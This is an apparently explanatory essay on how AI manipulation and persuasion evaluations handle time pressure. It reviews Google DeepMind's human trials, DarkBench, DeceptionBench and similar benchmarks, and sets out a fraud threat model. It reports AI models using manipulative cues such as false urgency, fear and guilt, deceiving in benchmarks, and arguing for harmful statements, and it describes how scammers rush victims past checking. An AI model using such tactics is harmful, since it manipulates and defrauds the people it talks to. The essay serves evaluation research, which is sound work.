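# Time-bounded persuasion and what AI manipulation evaluations measure

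## Time-bounded persuasion and the horizon of a test

Time-bounded persuasion means trying to get someone to take one action within a short period, such as clicking a link, making a payment or disclosing a security code, before they reflect or check. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. Psychologists study much of the same subject under the name "time pressure", and security specialists treat it as part of social engineering, which means deceiving people to get at the money or systems they control.

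The subject bears on AI because of how researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots, for the ability to persuade and manipulate. In a typical test, a volunteer states an opinion, chats with a model for several minutes, and then states the opinion again. The researchers take the shift as a measure of the model's influence. The question is whether these tests have the right horizon, meaning the time from first contact to the outcome that counts.

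Two kinds of fraud show why a test's time horizon might matter. In one, a caller claims to be from a government office, says the target has an unpaid debt and demands money within the hour. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warns that scammers want people to act "before you have time to think", and may tell them not to hang up so that they can't check the story. The other kind is mostly unhurried. A stranger befriends the target online, mentions an investment after some weeks, and lets the target watch a small stake appear to grow before asking for savings.

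A survey after a ten-minute chat does not closely resemble either phone fraud or investment fraud. A phone scammer needs the target to believe the story only until the money has gone, while an investment fraudster needs a belief that lasts for weeks, despite doubts and perhaps conversations with sceptical relatives.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The definitions that matter most for AI tests come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, many of them researchers at Google DeepMind. Its broadest term is influence, and persuasion is influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Persuasion is rational when it works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts,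 or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it relies on "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. It also works in the open, whereas manipulation in this account is covert.

Google DeepMind used most of this in its own human trials. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps manipulation as a subset of persuasion and describes coercion as a forced restriction of a person's choices. It also keeps the distinction between process harm, the damage that manipulation does to someone's reasoning whether or not it succeeds, and outcome harm, the bad belief or act that may follow. It measures process harm by propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics,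 and outcome harm by efficacy, which is how far the model changes what people believe or do. Arguments about the horizon of a test mostly concern efficacy.

The demand for money within the hour fits these categories awkwardly, because the deadline is stated openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts philosophers' accounts of manipulation into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. Accounts that require hidden influence have trouble with nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which the target usually notices, and with a caller who openly insists on haste. The caller does hide that their identity is false or that the deadline is invented, which makes the call deception whether or not the pressure counts as manipulation. If the caller also threatens arrest,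 the case moves towards coercion. El-Sayed and colleagues don't separate the two clearly, since they list threats among manipulative strategies but also describe verbal coercion as the use of forceful and threatening language. In practice, Google DeepMind seems to count pressure as manipulation. In the company's blog post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) gives the example of a model that uses fear to push someone into an ill-informed decision about their health.

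None of these definitions mentions duration, and they count a change in behaviour as fully as a change in belief, so a lie that extracts a security code in ten seconds is manipulation. If tests leave out such cases, it is because of how researchers built the tests. However, the 2024 taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues does give urgency little attention. It lists 37 model features as contributing to persuasion, including flattery and anchoring, but none is a deadline or a claim of scarcity. The closest are fearmongering and threats. El-Sayed and colleagues offer the list as a starting point, so the omission doesn't mean they judged urgency to be harmless.

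### Four measures of time

The word "horizon" covers at least four different quantities. Contact time is how long the persuader and the target interact. The decision window is how long the target has, or believes they have, before they must act. The number of contacts is how many separate times the persuader reaches the target. Measurement delay is the time between the influence and when researchers record its effect.

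Contact time, number of contacts, decision window and measurement delay can vary independently. If researchers survey people a month after a single ten-minute chat, the contact time is short and the measurement delay is long. When a company sends its staff one simulated phishing email, the single contact lasts seconds and the click is logged at once, though the recipient may have had all week to decide. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 3,500 people talked to AI systems over a month. The trial involved long contact time and many contacts, but it looked at attachment and well-being, not at an act due by a certain hour, so it had essentially no decision window. In the Google DeepMind study, participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model and gave their final view straight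 afterwards.

Existing schemes for classifying studies and attacks tend to measure time in only one way. *SPHERE* (2025), a template for describing evaluations of people working with AI, classifies a study as short-term if it lasts minutes or hours and long-term if it lasts days or more. This is sensible for studies of how people learn to use a tool, but it puts a relaxed ten-minute chat and a ten-minute ultimatum in the same category.

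*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) is a harder case. It proposes a model of fraud that uses AI-made voices, faces and messages, and its coding scheme for incidents includes a "decision window" field, with values from under five minutes to more than a day. But the codebook measures this window from the attacker's first contact to the victim's compliance. If a fraudster spent three weeks building trust and then allowed ten minutes for the transfer, the incident would be coded "multi-day", although the victim made the decisive choice in a rush. Ashraf codes only one incident, a 2024 case in Hong Kong in which an employee transferred about 25 million dollars after a video call with faked colleagues. Its entry combines two different values from the codebook, "compressed" with "same-day" in brackets.

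Most published criticism of test horizons holds that tests are too short. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) object that research on manipulative chatbots has concentrated on what is visible within a session, and they cite the Google DeepMind study as an example. They are concerned about persuasion spread across many sessions, and point to controlled studies of chatbot use lasting three to twelve weeks as a better approach. *Position* (2026), which argues for building models around users' well-being, makes a similar complaint, noting that the families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance and rarely a single catastrophic reply. Gausen also says that influence accumulates over time.

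The two complaints are compatible. A chat of several minutes with no deadline may be too short to show slow dependence and too relaxed to show how a person acts under time pressure. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), on emotional harms from AI, supports treating these cases separately because it argues that single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harms differ in kind, not just in duration. It also says that existing safety frameworks mostly cover single-turn harms. That is true of content moderation, which looks for bad outputs, but this coverage doesn't show that anyone has measured whether a person who receives one well-made message will act on it.

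### The threat model

Security engineers start with a threat model, which states who might attack whom, how and for what gain, and what defence the attacker has to get past. Testers use it to decide which features of a real attack the laboratory version must keep.

Here the attacker is a person or group that wants money or access and works with, or entirely through, an AI system that writes or speaks fluently. The attacker may know a little about the target, can approach many people at once, and needs to succeed with only a few. The target is anyone with something to hand over, such as savings, a password or the authority to approve a transfer, and need not be gullible. The attacker chooses the channel, usually phone, email, text message or video call. Its appearance is little proof of who is calling or writing, since callers can change the number the recipient sees. The target has between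 a few seconds and a few hours to decide whether to do something hard to reverse, such as sending a cryptocurrency payment, giving out the numbers on the back of a gift card or reading a login code aloud.

The remaining element is checking, which is any step the target takes to test the request against an independent source. The FTC recommends several such steps, including looking up an organisation's number instead of calling the one the caller gave, and telling a friend or relative what has happened before doing anything else. Most take minutes, and most would end the attack.

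So the order of events matters more than how long they take. If the target acts at time *A* and would finish a check at time *C*, the attacker needs *A* to come before *C* and can try to change either one. An invented deadline makes *A* earlier, while an instruction to stay on the line or keep the matter confidential delays *C* without necessarily hurrying the target. The slow investment fraud also needs *A* to come before *C*, and the attacker achieves this by winning so much trust that the target sees no reason to check.

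Ashraf gives the closest published precedent for this model. Ashraf's central idea is "decision compression", the deliberate reduction of the time and channels a victim has to confirm someone's identity before complying. It includes secrecy, appeals to authority and crowding out other channels as well as explicit deadlines, and that breadth seems right. The paper is weak evidence, because it relies on a single coded incident and, as Ashraf acknowledges, no controlled experiment has yet tested the model's variables.

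The threat model does not require a lasting change of mind. A target may pay, hang up, feel uneasy and realise the truth within twenty minutes. A questionnaire given then would detect no persuasion, even though the attack had completely succeeded.

### Urgency cues, time limits and fast acts

An urgency cue is a statement, true or false, that action is needed soon. A time limit is a real restriction on how long a person has to decide. Experimenters can impose time limits because a computer can move on to the next question when time runs out. A fraudster who calls and tells someone to act "within the hour" can rarely enforce that deadline, and so has to rely on urgency cues.

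Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues draw this distinction in *Inside Deception*, a short paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. They note that a constraint on time does not necessarily create pressure, and that what counts in deception is the perception of having too little time, which may not match the time available. To put a number on it they borrow from Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, who compare three models of how people perceive time pressure. The version that fitted best in a study of 197 people is

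*TP* = *J* × (*T*r − *T*a) / *T*r

where *T*r is the time a task requires, *T*a is the time available, and *J* converts the result to whatever rating scale the participants used. Suppose a target thinks that ringing the bank will take 15 minutes and the caller allows 5. The shortfall is 10 minutes out of 15, or about 0.67. If the target thinks the call to the bank will take 3 minutes, there is no shortfall. On this formula an attacker can raise the pressure without touching the deadline, by making the check look slow or difficult.

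A cue that time is short can make people choose worse even when the real time limit stays the same. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks, two of which lose money over the long run. All were told to pick each card within two seconds. At the start, the experimenters told one group that this was usually enough time to learn the task and the other that it was usually too little. On average, the first group drew from the good decks 22.5 more times than from the bad ones, compared with 9.1 more times for the second group. (The experimenters also varied the real time per card and found no significant effect, but they doubted that this manipulation had worked.) The study measured choices in a card game with play money, and nobody tried to persuade the students of anything, so it doesn't show that such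 a cue makes people comply.

Acting quickly is also different from acting under pressure. People open links within seconds out of habit, or because a message looks routine, even without a deadline. Someone who expects to be arrested by Friday may feel intense pressure for four days. Speed alone is therefore poor evidence that urgency influenced someone. To show that it did, a researcher has to compare responses to the same request with and without the urgent cue.

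### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The claim that AI manipulation tests use the wrong horizon has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that the tests miss the main danger, because most of the harm that AI manipulation makes possible comes through short, pressured acts, and measuring shifts of opinion after an unhurried chat reveals little about that harm. The weak form is that the tests leave out one class of danger, which may be large or small. The strong form implies the weak one, so anything that refutes the weak form refutes both.

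To support the weak form, it would be enough to show that current tests do not combine a short decision window, a single act with serious consequences and a real opportunity to check, and that scores on existing tests do not predict how a model would do on a test that did. King reports that a model's success at manipulating people in one domain, such as finance, did not predict its success in another, such as health. This is a reason not to assume that results carry over from opinions to rushed payments, though the finding concerns subject matter, not time. The weak form would fail if the models that shift opinions most were also the best at getting quick compliance, since opinion tests could then stand in for tests of compliance. It would also fail if a suitable test already existed. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues said they were developing evaluations in which a model persuades paid volunteers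 to do something innocuous, such as downloading a harmless fake virus. This is the right sort of single act, but they mention no deadline.

The strong form requires three further conditions. Losses would have to fall mainly in frauds where the decisive act comes quickly. Urgency would have to raise compliance above what the same request gets without it. AI would also have to provide uplift, meaning harm beyond what attackers achieve without it, and provide more of it in fast attacks than in slow ones. This last condition may not hold, because a caller who already succeeds with a telephone and a false name may gain little from a language model, while a model could take over the expensive human labour of weeks of patient, friendly conversation.

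Loss figures are the most direct evidence available. If slow frauds take most of the money, the strong form is hard to defend even if every laboratory finding about urgency holds up. The figures are not conclusive on their own, partly because a slow fraud can end in a hurried demand, and partly because consumer losses exclude intrusions, where one disclosed password may cost an organisation far more than any individual victim loses.

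## How current AI manipulation evaluations handle time

The weak form of the claim depends on the tasks participants do in existing tests. Akbulut and colleagues describe their test in the most detail. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind used the same methods for the manipulation results it published with that model, so the study also shows how one company tests for safety. The study had 10,101 participants in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

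### The Google DeepMind experiments

Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third, the control group, then turned over six cards carrying short written arguments. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In about half of these chats, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, which they call explicit steering. In the other half, which they call non-explicit steering, they gave it a hidden goal without instructions to use those tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The cards were one-sided too, so the experiments compare a biased chatbot with biased written arguments and don't measure how far the model would shift the views of someone who had read nothing.

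Afterwards participants marked their view again and received two requests, one of which involved money. In the policy experiments, they had discussed a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. The study then asked them to sign a petition and to donate some of their bonus (three dollars in the US) to a campaign group that, unknown to them, did not exist. In finance, they divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake an extra one-dollar bonus on their choice, believing it might double or halve. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply lasting three to seven days. The other request in finance and health was an offer to talk to an adviser.

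These decisions are real, though small, and measuring them improves on earlier experiments. Those were mostly on political persuasion and, according to Akbulut and colleagues, measured changes in belief, not behaviour. But the researchers describe no deadline for any of the decisions. They also told participants the truth at the end of the session, so a follow-up a month later would have had little effect left to measure.

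The model also never had to ask for the money. Its task was to win the participant over to a policy, a fund or a supplement, and the request for a donation or a stake appeared on the study's own pages after the chat had ended. A phone scammer asks for the money during the call, hears any hesitation and responds to it. Getting someone to hand over money at that moment may be a different skill from making a fund sound attractive, and the experiments could not detect it.

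### Beliefs moved more than money

The study used two measures of belief change. People who started out neutral or on the model's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. People who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. A shift from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a flip, while a shift from 5 to 45 does not.

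The results are odds ratios, where 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. In the finance experiments with explicit steering, 327 of the people in the chat group who had favoured the other fund switched and 175 did not (65% switched, odds of 1.87). In the card group, 153 switched and 282 did not (35% switched, odds of 0.54). The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, or 3.44. The ratios for explicit steering, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows.

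| Subject | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Petition or request for advice | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

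The model was much better at changing what people thought than what they did with a few dollars. In finance, 62% of the explicitly steered group staked some of their extra bonus, compared with 52% of the card group. In public policy, 15% donated, compared with 12%, a difference that could be chance. For the trial supply of supplements, the figures were 11% and 10%.

This gap has some bearing on the horizon question. If a large shift in belief goes with a small shift in spending minutes later, in the same people, then a belief score is a weak guide to what someone will do when a caller asks for a money transfer. The belief scores did carry some information about the money, however, since the three subject areas rank in the same order on flipped beliefs and on money, with finance first and health last. Three areas are too few to make much of that, and the order is different for petitions and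 advice, where public policy comes first.

The health results also show how much the control matters. Without explicit steering, the chatbot did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs about supplements (odds ratio 0.73). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about medical topics made it dull to talk to, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful on health than on other topics. But the health cards were also the most effective of the three sets, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from other users. A low score may therefore reflect a weak chatbot or an effective control. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, which is a reason to be careful about applying any of these numbers to another population, and even more so to another kind of attack.

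### Manipulative cues and false urgency

The researchers measured propensity by having a language model check every response in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group), casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% without it.

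Both percentages depend on a judging model whose accuracy varied. On clear examples that experts had labelled, it was right about 95% of the time. On a harder set, built largely from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who labelled a small sample of the hard cases agreed slightly with the judge (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and not at all with lay raters. The difference between the two conditions is more reliable than either rate, because the same judge marked both.

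The researchers put false urgency on the list because outside experts they consulted thought it one of the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate. The study defines it as pressing someone to decide or act by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. It seems to have been fairly rare. The three most frequent cues were fear, othering and guilt, so urgency made up at most a quarter of the total. The researchers chart each cue as a share of all the cues they found, not as the share of responses that contained it.

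The study also looked for links between cues and outcomes, using only cues with more than 100 observations. Othering and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more belief change, and appeals to fear or guilt with less. The study reports no link between urgency and belief change, and no significant association between any cue and what people did with their money or signatures.

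Even a precise estimate of urgency's effect would be hard to generalize. Someone discussing farm subsidies with a chatbot has no reason to decide by a deadline, so a model's claim that they must would be implausible. A null result would therefore be weak evidence about whether urgency works when a caller says that a bank account is being emptied.

The negative result for fear and guilt does not show that frightening people fails to persuade them, because the researchers did not assign fear to some conversations and withhold it from others. The model chose when to use it, and may well have chosen based on how the conversation was going. For example, it might turn to warnings after a participant dismisses its first, reasonable arguments. If that participant was always going to be hard to move and ends the chat unmoved, fear would correlate with failure even if it had no effect or helped a little.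 The same correlation would appear if people noticed the scaremongering and became more resistant.

The randomised part of the study offers a partial check on the second explanation. Explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses containing cues, and fear and guilt were among the most common. If those two cues made people much harder to persuade, the explicitly steered model should have persuaded fewer people about policy than the other model, but the two did about equally well, with odds ratios for flipped beliefs of 2.10 and 1.83 and no significant difference between them. Cues that helped persuasion may have cancelled out cues that hurt it. Testing this would require randomising the cues one at a time.

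### A test with no way to check

The campaign groups in the policy experiments were invented, and a quick search would have exposed them, so the researchers prohibited participants from leaving the browser window during the study. The rule is understandable, because some participants would otherwise have discovered the deception and spoiled the data. But it also removed a real attacker's biggest worry, that the target will finish checking, without the AI model having to do anything to prevent it.

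This could make the results overstate or understate how well the model would do at fraud. People who can't check may be easier to persuade than they would be at home, where they could search online or ask a spouse. But the rule also prevented the study from testing whether the model could talk someone out of checking, which may be how a capable manipulator does the most damage. Participants also had little reason to look anything up, because only a few dollars they had just been promised were at stake.

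Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested only text, and only cases in which the model itself does the persuading. They did not test AI as a tool for writing manipulative material that someone else sends, which leaves out most phishing. King reports that Google plans to extend the work to audio, video and images, and to agents, which are models that can act on their own. Audio would bring the tests closer to the phone call in the threat model, but they would also need a deadline to match it.

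### Tests without human targets

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and no ethics committee would approve one that tested whether a chatbot can recruit volunteers into terrorism. Many evaluations therefore use no human targets. Some have one model try to persuade another, and others only grade what a model writes.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the research organisation FAR.AI, scores only whether the model tries to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) gave the model under test 600 statements to argue for, ranging from harmless opinions to calls for violence. A second model played a person who started out disagreeing, rating their belief in the statement at 20 or less out of 100, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The evaluation ignores success because an argument that fails on one listener may work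 on another, which fits the threat model, where a few successes are enough.

Conversations in Kowal and colleagues' evaluation last three rounds by default, and the main results come from the model's first message alone. They chose three rounds after trying ten, because the models attempted to persuade less often as conversations went on, drifting off the subject or flattering the simulated user instead. This is one of the few findings in this literature about the effect of conversation length. It suggests that the models of that time were poor at sustaining attempts to persuade, but it would be risky to assume the same of current models.

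*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on models from late 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Persuasion attempts fell from about 90% of cases to 25% when the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies was changed from low to high. A test of willingness can therefore produce very different results for the same model, and an attacker can choose the setting that makes the model more willing.

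The judge in the original study agreed with human raters 84% of the time on whether a message was an attempt to persuade, but it could not reliably tell how strong the attempt was. When Kowal and colleagues asked models to write at one of 100 levels of intensity, the judge rarely identified the right level. This limitation matters for urgency because pressure can range from a gentle reminder to an ultimatum, and a yes-or-no score does not distinguish between them.

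*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots for dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. It put 660 prompts to each of 14 models and took one reply per prompt, so each interaction was a single exchange. Judging models found a dark pattern in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 30% to 61% between models. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date, but the choice of categories is still informative. The six categories are favouring the developer's own products, encouraging attachment to the chatbot, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while claiming to tidy it up. Urgency isn't among them, even though countdown timers are a familiar dark pattern in online shops. Kran and colleagues explain that they derived the categories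 mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. These companies benefit from keeping users, whereas a thief benefits from getting people to act quickly and not reconsider.

*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does not measure time pressure separately either. The benchmark has 150 scenarios in five areas of life, including financial fraud and the exploitation of romantic partners. One type of scenario, on selling to fans of celebrities, mentions artificial scarcity as a deceptive practice, but the scoring covers only whether the model's reasoning and reply are deceptive. Two of the three difficulty levels consist of a single prompt and reply. At the third, another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt until the model under test deceives or the exchange reaches a preset limit. The persistence and threats at this level are directed at the model. The benchmark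 does not include the person who would receive the lie or any decision they might make in a hurry.

Two further benchmarks use longer exchanges. OpenDeception, by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), has models act out dialogues based on 50 real-life cases of deception. One component infers from the model's reasoning whether it means to deceive, and another estimates how susceptible the user is. OpenDeception goes further than most benchmarks by estimating susceptibility, but it measures the user's trust rather than whether the user pays. PersuSafety, by Liu and colleagues (2025), tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure on the persuader affects those refusals. Its topics include money, privacy and careers.

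Some older tests measured acts closer to what a scammer wants. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to give it money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other model to say a particular word. Both have a single, countable outcome, so a quick success counts as much as a slow one. Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities used human participants. In a task called "click links", a chatbot with a hidden agenda tried to get a paid participant to follow a link during an otherwise ordinary conversation. This task is the closest of these tests to phishing, but it tested whether the participant would click and did not compare urgent requests with relaxed ones.

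Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers dispute whether language models, used as simulated targets, are adequate stand-ins for human minds. The problem is probably worse for time pressure than for argument. A model can weigh reasons in a way that at least resembles what people do, but it doesn't have a racing heart or a pan on the stove, and it has no bank to call unless the testers write one into the scenario. If told that only ten minutes remain, it may write like a flustered person because it has learned from such writing, but no one knows whether it would give in as often as a flustered person would.

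The Google DeepMind study contains some evidence that simulation also changes the persuader's behaviour. When models played the participants, 64.5% of responses contained manipulative cues with explicit steering and 22.3% without it, at least double the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and synthetic participants interact. They could also prompt the model more aggressively when there were no real people to protect, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

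### Company frameworks and European rules

Most large AI companies publish a framework listing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if a model has them. Google's now includes manipulation. King describes an "exploratory" threshold for models whose abilities someone could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The wording covers behaviour and sets no minimum duration, so a model that could talk thousands of people into hasty money transfers would seem to qualify. But like the experiments behind it, the threshold is limited to direct interaction between the AI and the person, so it would exclude a model that drafts persuasive emails for a criminal to send.

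Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro shows how hard it can be to apply such a threshold. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google reported that the model used manipulative tactics more than its predecessors but found no evidence that it was more effective. They note that the odds of belief change had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5, but the error bars were so wide that the difference was not significant. They think the most likely explanation is that the model really was more persuasive. That is a reasonable best guess from those figures, but the later and larger study gives some reason for caution, because more manipulation in that study often did not lead to more success.

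OpenAI has moved in the other direction. The original version of its Preparedness Framework included persuasion as a risk category, and the tests for it included MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked categories and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. There is a case for this with fraud, because investigators who look at real accounts can see attacks that worked on real people under time pressure, which no laboratory can ethically reproduce. But they see these attacks only after release, and only on the company's own services.

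The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models should assess. Akbulut and colleagues note that both the code and the EU's AI Act define manipulation mainly by its results. Article 5 of the Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Under this approach, if a pensioner loses their savings, the harm counts the same whether it took twenty minutes or a year.

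Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to test whether a model can cause it, so Google DeepMind uses small losses as an indicator. This substitute is probably least satisfactory for urgent requests. Urgent scams work largely because the target seems about to lose a lot, and an experiment with a three-dollar bonus can't reproduce that.

### The tests side by side

The table below compares the tests on the measures of time from the previous section, the chance to check, and the outcome scored. The decision window and the chance to check have no real equivalent in tests where the target is a model or there is no target.

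| Test | Contact time | Decision window | Chance to check | Outcome | Measurement delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind study (2026) | One chat, at least five exchanges | No deadline described | Policy participants had to stay in the browser window | Stated belief, petition or advice, small sums | None |
| Political persuasion experiments | Typically one chat of several minutes | Typically no deadline | Not part of the outcome | Stated belief | Often none |
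| Attempt to Persuade Eval | Three rounds, main results from the first | Simulated target | Simulated target | Whether the model tries to persuade | None |
| DarkBench | One reply | No target | No target | Presence of a dark pattern | None |
| DeceptionBench | One reply, or several turns at the third level | No target | No target | Deceptive reasoning or reply | None |
| OpenDeception | Simulated dialogue | Simulated target | Simulated target | Intent to deceive, estimated susceptibility | None |
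| PersuSafety | Several turns | Simulated target | Simulated target | Refusal of unethical persuasion | None |
| MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | Simulated conversation | Simulated target | Simulated target | Payment or keyword | None |

These tests involve only brief interactions. DarkBench and most of DeceptionBench involve a single reply, and the main results of the Attempt to Persuade Eval rest on a single message, so the contact is as short as in a phishing email. The human experiments run to a handful of exchanges, and a determined phone scammer may well keep someone talking for longer than that. It is therefore unfair to say that the tests have the wrong horizon because they measure sustained argument, whereas scams are quick.

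So making the tests shorter would not bring them closer to the attacks in the threat model. They lack a reason for the target to act now, a request that comes from the persuader, and a check that the target could make but might skip. "Click links" had the request and MakeMePay had the payment, but neither was designed to measure the effect of a deadline. On this evidence, the first half of the weak claim holds: none of the tests in the table combines a short decision window, a consequential act and a real opportunity to check.

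There is much less evidence for the second half of the claim, that scores on these tests would not predict how a model does under time pressure. Apart from the gap between beliefs and money in the Google DeepMind study, the most suggestive result comes from *DecepEval* (2026), which measured how often nine leading models deceive, in neutral conditions and then with an inducement to do so. Some models that were honest in neutral conditions became much more deceptive with the inducement, enough to reverse their rankings. Deception was also less frequent in software tasks where running the code would expose a false claim. Conditions might change how models rank on persuasion too, but this is weak evidence about deadlines because the inducements acted on the models rather than on the people they were talking to. None of the tests in the table compares how the same models do with people who are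 in a hurry and people who are not.

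## Experiments on longer and repeated conversations with AI

The tests described so far don't vary the decision window, but several large experiments bear on how long people talk to a model, how often they do so, and how long afterwards researchers ask for their views. A ten-minute test will miss most of AI's influence if that influence builds up over weeks and then lasts. But if a minute of contact produces most of the influence and the effect then fades, longer tests will reveal little about fast attacks.

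### What a conversation adds to a single message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, but they continued for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes.

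Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking with it. Conversation moved opinions 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more). The message still had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, although most people can read 200 words in about a minute.

This comparison doesn't isolate contact time, because a conversation also lets the model answer objections. Comparing long chats with short ones wouldn't isolate it either, because participants chose when to stop, and someone who leaves after two exchanges may be bored, annoyed or already convinced. The benefit of conversation also varies between experiments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which a six-turn chat changed attitudes to policy no more than a single generic message did. To measure the effect of extra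 time, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chats of different lengths, such as two or twenty minutes, which none of these experiments did.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The best-supported explanation for the added persuasive effect of conversation is that it gives people more information. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

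Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI models and several groups of people compete to change strangers' views on UK policy in text chats, which had a median length of six exchanges and 14 minutes. They measured opinion change against a chat about something non-political. Members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers, who typically had about 10,000 such conversations behind them, moved them by 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3, with weeks to prepare and prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points.

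The researchers then invited the debaters back and gave them about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held a version of it to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. The gap was then 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The slowed AI's conversations ran to as many exchanges as before, so people quitting early doesn't explain the lost lead. But it made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 human and AI groups in the comparison, the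 average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

This is good evidence that the AI's lead over experts came from how much it could write. It doesn't settle whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers restricted both together. It also doesn't show why more claims help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument a given reader finds convincing.

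Additional words also have diminishing returns. Multiplying the average reply length by the average number of exchanges gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the slowed one. The slowed AI used over 80% fewer words, but its effect was about 30% smaller. Like the earlier result for the 200-word message, this suggests that most of the persuasive effect comes from the first few hundred words.

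A brief exchange limits any advantage that depends on volume. At about 150 spoken words a minute, a two-minute phone call holds around 300 words, including the target's, and a text message holds fewer. If the AI's lead comes entirely from volume, a model on the phone should persuade only about as well as a very good human. This is some reason to doubt that AI makes each attempt at a quick fraud much more persuasive.

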